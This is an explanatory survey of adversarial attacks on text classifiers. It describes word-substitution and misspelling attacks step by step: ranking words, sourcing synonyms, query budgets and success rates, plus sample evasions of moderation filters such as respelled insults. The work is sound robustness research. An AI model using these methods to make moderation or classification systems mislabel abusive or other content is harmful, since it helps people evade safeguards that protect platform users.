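# Adversarial text examples and random noise as threats to deployed sentiment and topic classifiers

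## What are adversarial text examples, and what is random noise?

A text classifier sorts text into categories fixed in advance. Sentiment classifiers decide whether a text expresses a favourable or unfavourable opinion, and topic classifiers decide what it is about. An adversarial example is a text that someone has deliberately altered so that a classifier that labelled the original correctly mislabels the new version, even though the correct label has not changed. Random noise is a change to words or letters made without that aim, either by chance or through ordinary typing mistakes. Many classifiers handle noise well but adversarial examples badly, so it is hard to say how much the owner of a deployed classifier should worry.

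Companies use sentiment classifiers to process customer reviews in bulk. News services use topic classifiers to route articles, and online platforms use similar classifiers to decide which comments a human moderator should look at. Pang and Lee already had recommendation systems in mind in *Seeing stars* (2005), an early paper on film reviews. *Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) mentions commercial services including Google's tools for sentiment analysis and text categorisation, and the Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity.

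A classifier usually computes a confidence score for each category. The scores are probabilities that add up to 100%, and the category with the highest score is the answer. Some products return only these probabilities. *FlipJev* (2026), for example, describes a commercial model, Jev, that takes a fixed question, such as which topic a news text has, and returns a probability for each option. A high score doesn't guarantee a right answer, but changes in the score are informative. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) shows a hostile film review that a classifier labelled negative with 78.0% confidence. After a search procedure modelled on natural selection replaced five words, including "terrible" with "horrific" and "kids" with "youngsters", the classifier labelled the review positive with 59.8% confidence.

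Five datasets recur in this research:

- **IMDB** holds 50,000 strongly positive or negative film reviews, half for training and half for testing, from Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*.
- **MR** holds 10,662 extracts from film reviews, usually one sentence long, which Pang and Lee took from the website Rotten Tomatoes.
- **Yelp** holds customer reviews with star ratings. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, made a positive-or-negative version with 560,000 training and 38,000 test reviews.
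- **AG News**, which Zhang and colleagues also prepared, holds titles and short descriptions of news articles in four topic classes, with 7,600 articles for testing.
- **SNLI** holds 570,152 pairs of sentences from Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. The classifier must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

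SNLI is neither a sentiment nor a topic task, but attack papers use it so often alongside IMDB that leaving it out would lose half the evidence. In SNLI, attackers are usually allowed to change only the second sentence of each pair, which is about eight words long. An IMDB review averages 215 words, so attackers have far more places to make a change.

### Average error and worst-case error

F denotes the classifier, X a text and y its correct label. For each word that may change, a researcher lists the original word and replacements that should preserve y. The perturbation set Ω(X) contains every text formed by picking one entry from each list, so its size is the product of the list lengths. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, calculated that the median IMDB review has 10³¹ versions under their rules, and the largest set has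 10²⁷¹.

An adversarial example is then a text X′ in Ω(X) for which

F(X) = y, F(X′) ≠ y, and y is still the correct label of X′.

In *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022), Yang, Huang and colleagues give a formal definition with only the middle condition. They test only texts that the classifier already got right, and they assume that the candidate lists preserve meaning, an assumption other researchers dispute.

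Two quantities describe how F behaves on the whole set. The average error of a text is the share of its perturbation set that the classifier gets wrong:

average error(X) = (number of X′ in Ω(X) with F(X′) ≠ y) / (number of texts in Ω(X)).

The worst-case error is 1 if the classifier mislabels any member of Ω(X), and 0 otherwise. Averaging either type of error over a collection of test texts gives the classifier's overall error of that type. Yang and colleagues use the share of Ω(X) that the classifier still labels correctly, which is one minus the average error. They write it as PR, though "robust fraction" is a plainer name.

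Suppose that in the review "One of the best films he ever made," the word "best" may change to "better", "films" to "movies", and "made" to "delivered". (The word pairs come from Jia and colleagues; the review and the scores below are invented.) Each of the three words can be kept or replaced, so the perturbation set has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 members.

| Words in the review | Confidence in "positive" | Answer |
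|---|---|---|
| best, films, made (original) | 80% | positive |
| better, films, made | 65% | positive |
| best, movies, made | 72% | positive |
| best, films, delivered | 68% | positive |
| better, movies, made | 57% | positive |
| better, films, delivered | 53% | positive |
| best, movies, delivered | 60% | positive |
| better, movies, delivered | 45% | negative |

The classifier fails on one of the eight versions, so its average error on this review is 12.5% and its worst-case error is 100%. A tester who draws one version at random will miss the failure seven times out of eight, while an attacker who tries all eight will always find it. If the review had twenty replaceable words instead of three, and still only one combination that caused a failure, the average error would drop to about one in a million, but the worst-case error would still be 100%.

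The worst-case error can never be lower than the average error, but it doesn't show how many versions of a text the classifier gets wrong. A review with a million versions counts as a failure whether the classifier mislabels one of them or half a million. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) makes a similar distinction for photographs. It compares average performance under blur, fog and similar damage with performance under the worst small change tailored to the classifier. Its average weights each type of damage to approximate how often it occurs in the world. An average over randomly drawn word combinations has no such weights, so it estimates a deployed system's error rate only if users choose synonyms at random.

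Average error is also easier to measure than worst-case error. Random sampling estimates the average well even when the set of possible versions is astronomically large. Yang and colleagues calculate that 5,000 random versions of a text are enough to come within 2.5 percentage points of the true value with a probability of at least 99.5%. Sampling does not work for the worst case. An attack that finds a misclassified version proves that the classifier can fail on that text, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. Attack results therefore give a lower limit on worst-case error, while an upper limit requires a proof that covers every version in the set. The share of texts for which such a proof succeeds is the certified accuracy.

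Papers report attack results in two ways that readers easily confuse. The attack success rate is the share of texts the classifier originally got right for which the attack found a misclassified version. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that the classifier still gets right after the attack has tried each one. If a classifier is right about 90% of texts and an attack succeeds on half of those, the success rate is 50% and the accuracy under attack is 45%.

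### Four things called noise

"Noise" covers several kinds of change, and a classifier that withstands one of them may not withstand another.

The average error above applies to uniform random word swaps. A program replaces each word with an entry drawn from its list with equal probability, without using the classifier's output. Small changes to this procedure matter. Zhang and colleagues added randomly altered texts to their training data, but their procedure favoured few replacements and the closest synonyms in a thesaurus, so their noise was much gentler than a uniform draw.

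Random character edits insert, delete or swap letters. In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019), for instance, each word had a 60% chance of staying unchanged and a 10% chance of getting each of four types of spelling error.

Natural noise consists of the typos, slang, odd wording and speech transcription errors that ordinary users produce without meaning to mislead. Researchers collect it from records of people correcting one another, such as Wikipedia's edit histories. It looks different from random changes to letters. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (2017) examined about forty real errors in German and traced 34% to the sounds of the language (as in "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem") and 32% to missing letters. The sample is tiny, but it fits the paper's larger finding that translation systems trained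 only on artificial noise did poorly on natural noise. The 2019 study did get artificial noise to help, but it still used natural noise for its tests because that better reflects what a deployed system receives.

People also misspell words on purpose without checking them against any classifier. Users write "diiirty" for emphasis or "republikan" out of contempt, and some respell words to get past a filter. *NoisyHate* (2023), a test collection for content moderation, gives "russ!an" as a typical case. *CRYPTEXT* (2023) is a searchable dictionary of more than two million words and respellings found in human writing. Machine-made respellings often don't resemble human ones. Le and colleagues used TextBugger, an attack program that imitates human typos, to respell about 3,000 offensive words, and only 7.1% of the results appeared in 34 million comments on news sites. The figure for their own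 program, ANTHRO, was 55.7%, but ANTHRO has an advantage because it takes its respellings from human writing.

Any of these changes can become an attack if they are chosen because they fool the classifier. ANTHRO's respellings are harmless as a list, but they become adversarial examples when a program finds the words the classifier relies on most, tries the listed respellings in those places and stops when the answer changes. Similarly, "better movies delivered" is an adversarial example if someone picked it because it fools the classifier, but a random perturbation if it was picked by chance. The distinction is less clear in practice, since a commenter who keeps respelling an insult until the post goes through is running a slow attack by hand.

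### Why a change to a text always shows

Research on adversarial examples developed largely around images, where changes can be invisible because an attacker can alter each of the many thousands of numbers that make up an image by an amount too small to see. In text, an attacker must either replace a word or leave it alone, and as Alzantot and colleagues point out, any reader who compares the two versions will see the difference. Replacing one word can also reverse the meaning of a sentence, whereas a faint change to one pixel doesn't alter the meaning of a photograph. Some text changes are still invisible, because certain characters look identical on screen but reach the classifier as different symbols.

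Text therefore needs a different standard. For an image, researchers can cap the size of the change and assume that people will not notice anything below the cap. For a text, they ask whether a reader would still give it the same label, and they try to ensure this indirectly by restricting the candidate words and the share of words that may change. Alzantot and colleagues allowed changes to at most 20% of an IMDB review, and Yang and colleagues set the limit at 25%. These limits are conventions. A perturbation set with looser word lists contains more apparent errors for an attack to find, but some of them will be texts whose meaning has really changed, so a success rate means little without the rules on which changes were allowed.

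### What an attacker wants, may change and can see

The result of an attack also depends on what the attacker wants, knows, can query and may change. These assumptions make up the threat model. The US standards agency NIST (2025) similarly classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It dates the first adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004.

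An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce the specific wrong label the attacker wants. With only two labels, as in IMDB, the two goals are the same. With the four topics of AG News they differ, and the targeted goal is at least as hard because every targeted success is also an untargeted one. In moderation, Le and colleagues tested only whether abusive comments could pass as harmless, since few people want the reverse.

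An attacker who writes a review controls all of its text, while one who tampers with a longer document may control only a single passage. In *FlipJev*'s tests, the attacker could add words to the end of the text but could not change the question the model had to answer. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) also considers attackers who can edit a category's description or add a new category, which is possible where categories and their descriptions come from an editable policy or catalogue.

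What the attacker can see comes in three grades:

- With **white-box access** the attacker sees the model's internals and can calculate which replacement would move the score most.
- With **score-based access** the attacker submits texts and reads the confidence scores.
- With **hard-label access** the attacker learns only the final answer.

Many papers call both score-based and hard-label access "black-box", and some call score-based access "grey-box", so it is safer to state what the attacker can see. The two kinds of access differ greatly, as the table of eight reviews illustrates. An attacker who can read the scores sees confidence fall from 80% to 65% when "better" replaces "best", and learns from one attempt that this swap helps. An attacker with hard-label access sees only "positive" after the same attempt, and after every other attempt until one succeeds.

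That is why the query budget, the number of texts the attacker may submit, matters more when only labels are visible. According to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), hard-label attacks often need up to tens of thousands of very similar queries. NIST gives a lower figure for recent black-box methods, typically fewer than 1,000 queries. Neither figure is specific to text.

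Researchers disagree about which level of attacker access is realistic. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) treats hard-label access as the most practical assumption because most applications show only the label. Jev is a counterexample, since it returns a probability for every option. White-box access is even rarer for an outsider, but NIST justifies studying it because it tests a system against the strongest opponent it could face.

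## How does an attack find the words that change a classifier's answer?

An attacker cannot try all 10³¹ versions of a typical film review. With score-based access, an attack can instead replace words one at a time, keeping only the replacements that lower the classifier's confidence in the correct label, until the classifier gives a wrong answer. Most attacks published since 2018 work this way. They differ in where they get replacement words, the order in which they try them, and which changes they rule out.

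### The genetic attack

Alzantot and colleagues built their attack around a routine named Perturb, which changes one word of a text. Perturb first picks a word at random. It skips common articles and prepositions, such as "a" and "to", and favours words with many close synonyms. Then it takes three steps:

1. It looks up the eight nearest neighbours of the word in a collection of word vectors and drops any that lie farther away than 0.5.
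2. It puts each remaining neighbour into the text and keeps the four that best fit the surrounding words, according to a language model (a program that estimates how probable a sequence of words is).
3. It submits those versions to the classifier and keeps the one with the highest score for the label the attacker wants.

A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word. Alzantot and colleagues started with GloVe, a collection of vectors computed from which words occur near each other in large bodies of text. Words used in similar ways lie close together in GloVe, but opposites are used in similar ways too. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) noticed in *TEXTBUGGER* that "better" is the nearest neighbour of "worst" in some vector collections. Swapping those two words would change the correct label, so the result would not be an adversarial example. Alzantot and colleagues therefore applied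 counter-fitting, a correction that moves synonyms closer together and antonyms farther apart.

As the paper describes it, Perturb looks up the neighbours of the word currently in the text, so a word that changes twice could end up farther from the original than the 0.5 limit allows. The version in TextAttack, a public toolkit for attacks on language classifiers, prevents this by never changing the same word twice.

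The genetic algorithm begins by calling Perturb 60 times on the original text, which gives a population of 60 versions with one changed word each. The fitness of a version is the classifier's score for the target label. If the fittest version receives that label, the attack stops. Otherwise, the fittest version passes unchanged into the next generation, and the algorithm breeds 59 others. For each child, it draws two parents, favoring fitter versions, and takes each word from either parent with equal chance (crossover). Perturb then changes one more word in the child (mutation). The attack fails if 20 generations pass without success or if it exceeds the limit on changed words.

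In the hostile film review from the previous section, the target label was "positive". The classifier scored the original 78.0% "negative", so its fitness was 22.0%, and the search raised it to 59.8%. The attack replaced "terrible" with "horrific" twice and "horrifying" once, "considered" with "regarded", and "kids" with "youngsters". It changed five of about 40 words, and the 20% limit would have allowed eight.

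Versions in the first population have one changed word. A child can inherit one change from each parent and gain a third by mutation, and a child in the next round can have seven. Five changes therefore take at least two rounds of breeding. The replacements look like odd choices for making a review more positive. "Horrific acting" is no kinder than "terrible acting", and "regarded" and "youngsters" express no opinion. "The one part I regarded slightly funny" is also poor English, which the language model did not filter out.

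### What the search costs

The settings put a ceiling on the number of queries. Perturb submits at most four versions each time it runs, so the first population costs up to 60 × 4 = 240 queries. Each generation then scores 60 versions and breeds 59 children at up to four queries each:

60 + 59 × 4 = 296 queries per generation

240 + 20 × 296 = 6,160 queries per text

Storing earlier scores lowers the maximum to 4,960 queries, because Perturb has already obtained the score of every version it returns, which makes the 60 fitness queries repeats.

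Other implementations need more queries and time. In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) ran the genetic attack on 50 IMDB reviews and averaged 6,493 queries. On news articles averaging 885 words, the average was 28,508. Both averages are above the ceiling, so their version evidently scored more candidates per step than the original settings allow. It took about 43 minutes per IMDB review, whereas Alzantot and colleagues had reported 43.5 seconds for a successful attack, on a single graphics processor and with every review cut to 100 words.

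### What the genetic attack achieved

Alzantot and colleagues attacked an LSTM, a neural network that reads text one word at a time. It classified 90% of IMDB test reviews correctly, and they drew 1,000 reviews at random from the ones it got right. The attack succeeded on 97% of them and changed 14.7% of the words on average. Accuracy under attack would therefore be about 2.7%, which is 3% of the original 90%.

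The SNLI test used 500 sentence pairs and a model with 83% accuracy. The attack had to turn "implies" into "contradicts" or the reverse, and could change up to a quarter of the second sentence. That sentence averaged nine words, so a typical attack could change two. The attack succeeded on 70% of pairs. In one pair, the first sentence described a runner in purple striving for the finish line, and the second was "A runner wants to head for the finish line." Replacing "runner" with "racer" changed the model's answer from "implies", with 86% confidence, to "contradicts", with 43% confidence, which was the highest score among the three labels.

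Alzantot and colleagues also report a "Perturb baseline", which succeeded on 52% of the IMDB reviews and changed 19% of the words. It applies Perturb repeatedly to a single version of the text. Perturb picks the position of each word at random but uses the classifier's scores to choose the replacement. The baseline is therefore a greedy search, meaning one that takes the best step available and never goes back. The 45-point gap between its success rate and the full attack's 97% measures what a population adds to that search, not the advantage of adversarial choice over random noise. A control for random noise would have drawn the replacements by chance as well.

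The 97% success rate also depends on the attack's exact rules. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) reran the attack in *TextAttack*, the paper that introduced the toolkit. They used a faster language model to compare each new version with the original text instead of the previous version. Under this stricter check, the attack succeeded on 73.0% of 100 IMDB reviews against their own LSTM. Its success rate against an LSTM trained on AG News was 27.7%.

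### Ranking words by deleting them

The genetic attack spends many of its queries on words that hardly matter to the classifier. TextBugger, the attack that Li, Ji and colleagues designed, starts by finding the words that do. It deletes each word in turn and records how far confidence in the correct label falls:

importance of word w = F_y(X) − F_y(X without w),

where F_y is the classifier's score for the correct label y. The review from the previous section, "One of the best films he ever made," had a score of 80% for "positive". With invented numbers again, the deletions might give:

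| Deleted word | Confidence in "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| best | 44% | 36 points |
| ever | 70% | 10 points |
| made | 73% | 7 points |
| films | 76% | 4 points |
| any one of the other four words | 79% | 1 point |

The attack now goes down the ranking. Replacing "best" with "better" lowers the score to 65%. "Ever" has no permitted replacement, so the attack moves on to "made" and replaces it with "delivered", which lowers the score to 53%. Replacing "films" with "movies" lowers it to 45%, and the answer becomes "negative". The attack uses twelve queries in total: one for the original, eight for the deletions and three for the replacements.

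For this short review, trying all eight versions would have taken fewer queries than the ranked attack. But a text with twenty replaceable words and one candidate for each has about a million versions, and the ranked attack needs at most 41 queries. For a text of W words with T candidates per word, it needs at most 1 + W + W × T queries. Doubling the length of the text roughly doubles this maximum, whereas the number of possible versions grows exponentially.

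TextBugger takes a shortcut with long documents by first submitting each sentence on its own, discarding those that don't get the document's label, and starting with the one that gets it with the most confidence. It then generates five variants of each important word and keeps whichever lowers the score most. For "foolish", the variants are "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh", "fo0lish" and "silly". The misspellings work because many classifiers have a fixed vocabulary and treat every string outside it as the same unknown word. For such a classifier, misspelling a word has almost the same effect as deleting it, so the deletion score predicts the misspelling's effect well.

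With white-box access, an attack can rank words using the model's gradients instead of deleting them. The gradients measure how fast the score changes as each word's vector changes. Using gradients, TextBugger succeeded on 86.7% of IMDB reviews against an LSTM, changing 6.9% of the words.

Studies differ on how much the ranking itself helps. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) presented TextFooler, which also ranks words by deletion. They tested it on BERT, a language model that is trained to guess hidden words and that developers can adapt for classification. On the MR film reviews, the attack cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% with the ranking, but only to 68.3% when it picked positions at random. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) ran a similar comparison with BERT on the same dataset and found a much smaller benefit. Deletion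 ranking raised the success rate from 48.8% to 53.6% with one of their three sources of candidate words, but with the other two, the rates for ranked and random orders were within a percentage point of each other.

Jin and colleagues let both attacks change the same share of words, so changing unimportant words left fewer changes for important ones. Yoo and colleagues let each attack continue until it had tried every word. The random-order attack therefore reached the important words eventually, but it changed 8.2% of the words in a Yelp review, compared with 6.9% for deletion ranking. Ranking therefore matters most under a tight limit on changed words. In both experiments, the random-order attack still used the classifier's scores to choose each replacement, so these results don't measure the effect of random noise.

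### Where the replacement words come from

TextFooler takes its candidates from counter-fitted vectors, as the genetic attack does, but considers more of them. It starts with the 50 nearest neighbours of each word and removes those that are a different part of speech. It then compares the whole altered text with the original using a sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a vector, and rejects versions whose vector points in too different a direction. If several candidates flip the label, TextFooler picks the one with the highest sentence similarity. If none does, it keeps the one that lowers the correct label's score most and moves on to the next word.

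When deleting a word changes the answer by itself, TextFooler ranks the word by the fall in the old label's score plus the rise in the new label's score. In the example above, deleting "best" takes "positive" from 80% to 44% and "negative" from 20% to 56%, so "best" gets a score of 72 points instead of 36. Against an LSTM on IMDB, TextFooler reduced accuracy from 89.8% to 0.3% while changing 5.1% of the words, using an average of 666 queries per review. BERT's accuracy fell less, from 90.9% to 13.6%, with an average of 1,134 queries.

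PWWS, short for "probability weighted word saliency", gets its synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database compiled by people. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, also let it replace names. A place name, for instance, may give way to the place name that occurs most often in texts of the other classes. That is a powerful move against a topic classifier, though replacing one place with another is hardly a synonym swap. The attack orders words by

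H_i = softmax(S)_i × ΔP_i.

S_i is the fall in the correct label's score when an "unknown" symbol replaces word i, and ΔP_i is the fall when the word's best replacement is used instead. The softmax turns the values of S into positive weights that add up to one. The formula is meant to favour words that matter to the classifier and also have an effective synonym, but in practice the synonym's effect counts for more. Suppose the values of S for "best", "made" and "films" match the deletion scores of 0.36, 0.07 and 0.04. The weights are then nearly equal, in the ratio 1.43 to 1.07 to 1.04, so the order depends mostly on the falls from the replacements, which are 15, 12 and 8 points.

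PWWS reduced the accuracy of a convolutional network on IMDB from 86.6% to 5.5% by changing only 3.8% of the words. It was less effective against the same type of network on AG News, where accuracy fell from 90.6% to 56.7%. PWWS must query the classifier with every synonym of every word before it makes its first change.

Dictionaries and word vectors both ignore context. "Broke" is a synonym of "poor", but nobody writes that the service in a restaurant was broke. Two attacks from 2020 deal with this by asking BERT for words that fit the sentence. They go about it differently:

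- **BERT-Attack** leaves the original word in place while BERT makes its suggestions. Li, Ma and colleagues explain the choice with the sentence "I like the cat": if the last word is hidden, "dog" fits just as well. Their attack takes the top 48 suggestions for each position from a single run of BERT, and for sentiment tasks it removes antonyms with a synonym dictionary. It ranks the words of the text by hiding each one from the classifier and measuring the fall in score.
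- **BAE**, by Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, hides the word and takes the top 50 suggestions. For "the food was good" BERT may well propose "bad", so BAE relies on a part-of-speech check and a sentence encoder to throw out unsuitable words. It can also insert new words beside important ones, which none of the earlier attacks in this section do.

BERT-Attack reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy on IMDB from 90.9% to 11.4% with 454 queries per review, fewer than half as many as TextFooler used. In a separate test by Garg and Ramakrishnan, BAE reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 85.0% to 46.0% by replacing words, to 31.0% by inserting them, and to 16.0% by doing both at the same positions. In one of their insertion examples, BERT labelled "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises" negative, although the added "lovely" and "pleasant" should, if anything,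 have made the review more positive.

BERT-Attack and BAE draw on nearly the same pool of words, so they show how much the constraints matter. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, ran four attacks from the toolkit on the same BERT classifiers, with 1,000 test texts from each dataset:

| Attack | Candidate words | Minimum sentence similarity | Success on AG News | Success on Yelp |
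|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 neighbours in counter-fitted vectors | 0.878 | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | none | 65.0% | 92.2% |
| BERT-Attack | 48 suggestions from BERT | 0.2 | 79.4% | 93.5% |
| BAE | 50 suggestions from BERT | 0.936 | 14.3% | 31.5% |

The similarity scale has a maximum of 1, so BERT-Attack's minimum of 0.2 rules out very few altered texts. BAE's minimum is much stricter, and its success rate on AG News is 65 points lower. The attacks also differ in other ways, such as BAE's part-of-speech check, so the gap isn't evidence that BERT-Attack has a better search method. A high score from a sentence encoder doesn't guarantee that the altered text keeps its original meaning, a problem covered in a later section.

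### Search method or word list?

Morris and colleagues describe every attack as a combination of four parts: a goal, a set of constraints, a source of changes and a search method. They sorted 16 published attacks this way and found that many parts recur. The scheme also reveals a weakness in the early comparisons. Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler beat the genetic attack on IMDB, by 99.7% to 97.0%, but the two attacks differed in their search methods, numbers of candidates and checks on the text, so the comparison cannot show which difference was responsible.

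Yoo and colleagues isolated the effect of the search method by giving each method the same candidates and constraints. Two of the methods use neither deletion nor breeding. Beam search tries every permitted change to a text, keeps the best few versions (eight in the table below), and repeats the process on each. Particle swarm optimisation moves a population of 60 versions towards the best ones found so far. The table gives success rates against BERT on Yelp reviews, with the average number of queries in brackets. HowNet is a database that divides word meanings into basic units, and words that share units count as interchangeable.

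| Search method | Counter-fitted vectors | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.9% (61) | 53.9% (118) | 72.3% (279) |
| Deletion ranking | 33.7% (189) | 54.3% (238) | 91.9% (364) |
| PWWS ranking | 35.3% (259) | 58.2% (395) | 95.1% (1,300) |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% (5,098) | 62.1% (8,257) | 89.3% (11,015) |
| Beam search | 42.7% (5,546) | 67.3% (9,674) | 95.6% (19,810) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 74.9% (28,971) | 96.6% (62,346) |

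Switching from the worst search method to the best, with the same candidate words, raises the success rate by 17 to 24 points. Switching from counter-fitted vectors to HowNet as the source of candidates, with the same search method, raises it by 42 to 60 points. The choice of candidate words and the similarity rules that come with it therefore affect the success rate much more than the search method does. Most papers, however, presented a new search method as their main contribution.

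The genetic algorithm did poorly in the comparison. Across 15 combinations of classifier, dataset and word list, it used more queries than beam search in 11 and had a higher success rate in only one. The original finding that a population-based search beats greedy search by 97% to 52% still holds, but the greedy search in that experiment was weak because it picked its positions at random. An attacker limited to a few hundred queries per review would do better with deletion ranking, which on Yelp with HowNet words had a higher success rate than the genetic algorithm and used about one-thirtieth as many queries.

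### Changing a single word

Many successful attacks need very few changes. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) found that 17.0% of TextFooler's successful attacks on a BERT classifier on AG News, and 49.2% on MR, changed only one word. The same words also recurred across attacks. For instance, inserting "online" repeatedly changed the classifier's label for business stories to technology.

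They therefore turned the usual procedure around. Instead of taking a text and looking for its weak words, their SP-Attack looks for words that are dangerous in any text. The flip capability of a word, written κ, is the share of correctly classified texts whose label changes when that word replaces some other word in them:

κ(w) = (number of texts that w can flip from some position) / (number of correctly classified texts).

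Computing κ exactly means putting every word of the vocabulary into every position of every text. For AG News, this took 197 hours on one graphics processor and showed that 95% of the words could each flip at least 6.5% of the texts. Both percentages include changes that stop the sentence from making sense, so they overstate what an attacker could use.

SP-Attack estimates κ with less computation. It hides one position in a text, uses gradients to predict the effect of each possible word there, and tests only the most promising words on the classifier. It then takes the 50 words with the highest κ and tries them in different positions of a new text. Among the versions that change the label, it selects the one that is most fluent and most similar to the original. It succeeded on 82.7% of AG News texts and 93.5% of MR reviews, compared with 65.2% and 72.4% for TextFooler.

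Calculating the gradients requires white-box access, but it has to be done only once. Xu and colleagues point out that an insider could compute the list of words and leak it. Anyone who had the list could then attack the classifier with a handful of queries, without white-box access.

### Which of these attacks researchers still use

The success rates from 2018 to 2020 were measured on LSTMs, small convolutional networks and early versions of BERT, the most common of which has 110 million parameters. They cannot be applied to classifiers built on today's large language models. Researchers still use some of the attacks, however. In the July 2025 revision of their paper, Xu and colleagues used TextFooler and BAE as baselines, along with CLARE, a 2021 attack that, like BAE, takes its words from a language model. They did not run the genetic attack, PWWS or BERT-Attack.

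TextAttack still includes the genetic attack, with a warning that the attack's language model is very slow and a recommendation to use the faster variant. Newer work also includes attacks that don't rely on synonyms. In *FlipJev* (2026), the attacker adds words to the end of the text without changing the original wording.

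## How much more often do chosen changes succeed than random ones?

Unlike the random-order attacks in the previous section, the control in Li and colleagues' 2018 tests of TextBugger tested random noise. It modified a randomly chosen 10% of the words in each text without using any information from the classifier. They compared it with the white-box version of TextBugger on three classifiers: logistic regression (a simple linear model), a convolutional network and an LSTM.

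| Classifier | Dataset | Accuracy before | Success of random changes | Success of TextBugger | Words TextBugger changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MR | 73.7% | 2.1% | 92.7% | 6.1% |
| Logistic regression | IMDB | 82.1% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 4.9% |
| Convolutional network | MR | 78.1% | 1.5% | 85.1% | 9.8% |
| Convolutional network | IMDB | 89.4% | 1.3% | 90.5% | 4.2% |
| LSTM | MR | 80.1% | 1.8% | 80.2% | 10.2% |
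| LSTM | IMDB | 90.7% | 0.8% | 86.7% | 6.9% |

TextBugger succeeded 35 to 108 times as often as random changes, and in five of the six tests it changed fewer words. In an IMDB review of average length, the random method changed about 21 words, while TextBugger's attack on logistic regression changed about 10.

These ratios probably exaggerate the benefit of choosing which words to change, because the attack had other advantages. TextBugger could compare five variants of each word and keep changing words until the label changed, whereas the control seems to have had a single attempt at each text. Li and colleagues also don't specify how the control changed words. If it mostly used close synonyms, while the attack could produce misspellings that the classifier didn't recognise, some of the gap comes from the type of edit.

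A fair comparison would test chosen and random changes with the same replacements for each word, the same limit on changed words, the same checks on the finished text and the same number of tries. The only difference would be that the chosen changes are based on the classifier's output. None of the studies below meets all of these conditions, but several control for something that the TextBugger test did not.

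### Same edits, different words

Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, compared chosen words with random ones while keeping the type of edit the same. Their attack, DeepWordBug, changes one letter in each word it targets, which usually turns the word into one the classifier doesn't know. It picks the words by submitting parts of the text with and without each word and measuring how much the score changes. The control changed letters in the same way but picked the words at random. Both methods could make up to 30 edits per text, and neither tried alternative misspellings. The table shows the accuracy of an LSTM that reads the text in both directions.

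| Dataset | Task | Before | Random words | Chosen words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 news topics | 90.5% | 89.3% | 24.8% |
| Yahoo! Answers | 10 question topics | 73.4% | 65.7% | 23.5% |
| Yelp | positive or negative | 95.9% | 95.4% | 46.2% |
| Amazon reviews | positive or negative | 95.5% | 93.9% | 36.2% |
| Enron emails | spam or not | 96.4% | 67.8% | 48.1% |

The contrast is as sharp for topics as for sentiment. On AG News, random edits lowered accuracy by 1.2 points and chosen edits lowered it by 65.7. The 1.2-point drop is suspiciously small, because an AG News text averages about 41 words and 30 edits would turn most of them into unknown words. The random-edit test needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

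The results for a second network, which reads letters instead of words, are easier to believe. Thirty random edits altered about 5% of the characters in an AG News text. They lowered accuracy from 90.0% to 82.4%, while thirty chosen edits lowered it to 30.8%.

Random edits can also do harm. In the Enron result, they altered only about 16% of the words in an average email, yet accuracy fell by 28.6 points, more than half the drop that the chosen edits caused.

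*Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model* (2019) reports another early test consistent with the sentiment results. Random edits reduced a convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB by 2.46% of its original value, and DeepWordBug reduced it by 68.73%.

### Same synonyms, same limit

Gao and colleagues measured the value of choosing which words to change. In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) provide a similar test for choosing the replacements. They ran two procedures that pick words at random and replace them with WordNet synonyms, changing at most 20% of the text. One picks each synonym at random, while the other picks the synonym that changes the classifier's confidence most.

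The tests covered RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained relative of BERT, a convolutional network, and an LSTM. The second dataset, SST-2, consists of single sentences from film reviews. The table gives accuracy after each procedure, with the genetic attack for comparison.

| Classifier | Dataset | Before | Random synonym | Most damaging synonym | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | IMDB | 93.4% | 87.3% | 41.5% | 47.7% |
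| Convolutional network | IMDB | 86.0% | 73.0% | 14.0% | 10.7% |
| LSTM | IMDB | 83.1% | 64.7% | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| RoBERTa | SST-2 | 94.9% | 87.2% | 68.9% | 40.8% |
| Convolutional network | SST-2 | 84.0% | 71.8% | 50.3% | 19.6% |
| LSTM | SST-2 | 85.2% | 73.4% | 48.5% | 21.3% |

For RoBERTa on IMDB, these accuracies correspond to a success rate of about 7% for random synonyms and 56% for chosen ones. Across the six rows, choosing the synonym multiplies the success rate by roughly three to nine. (The rates are approximate, because the starting accuracies on IMDB come from the whole test set and the attacks from 2,000 reviews.)

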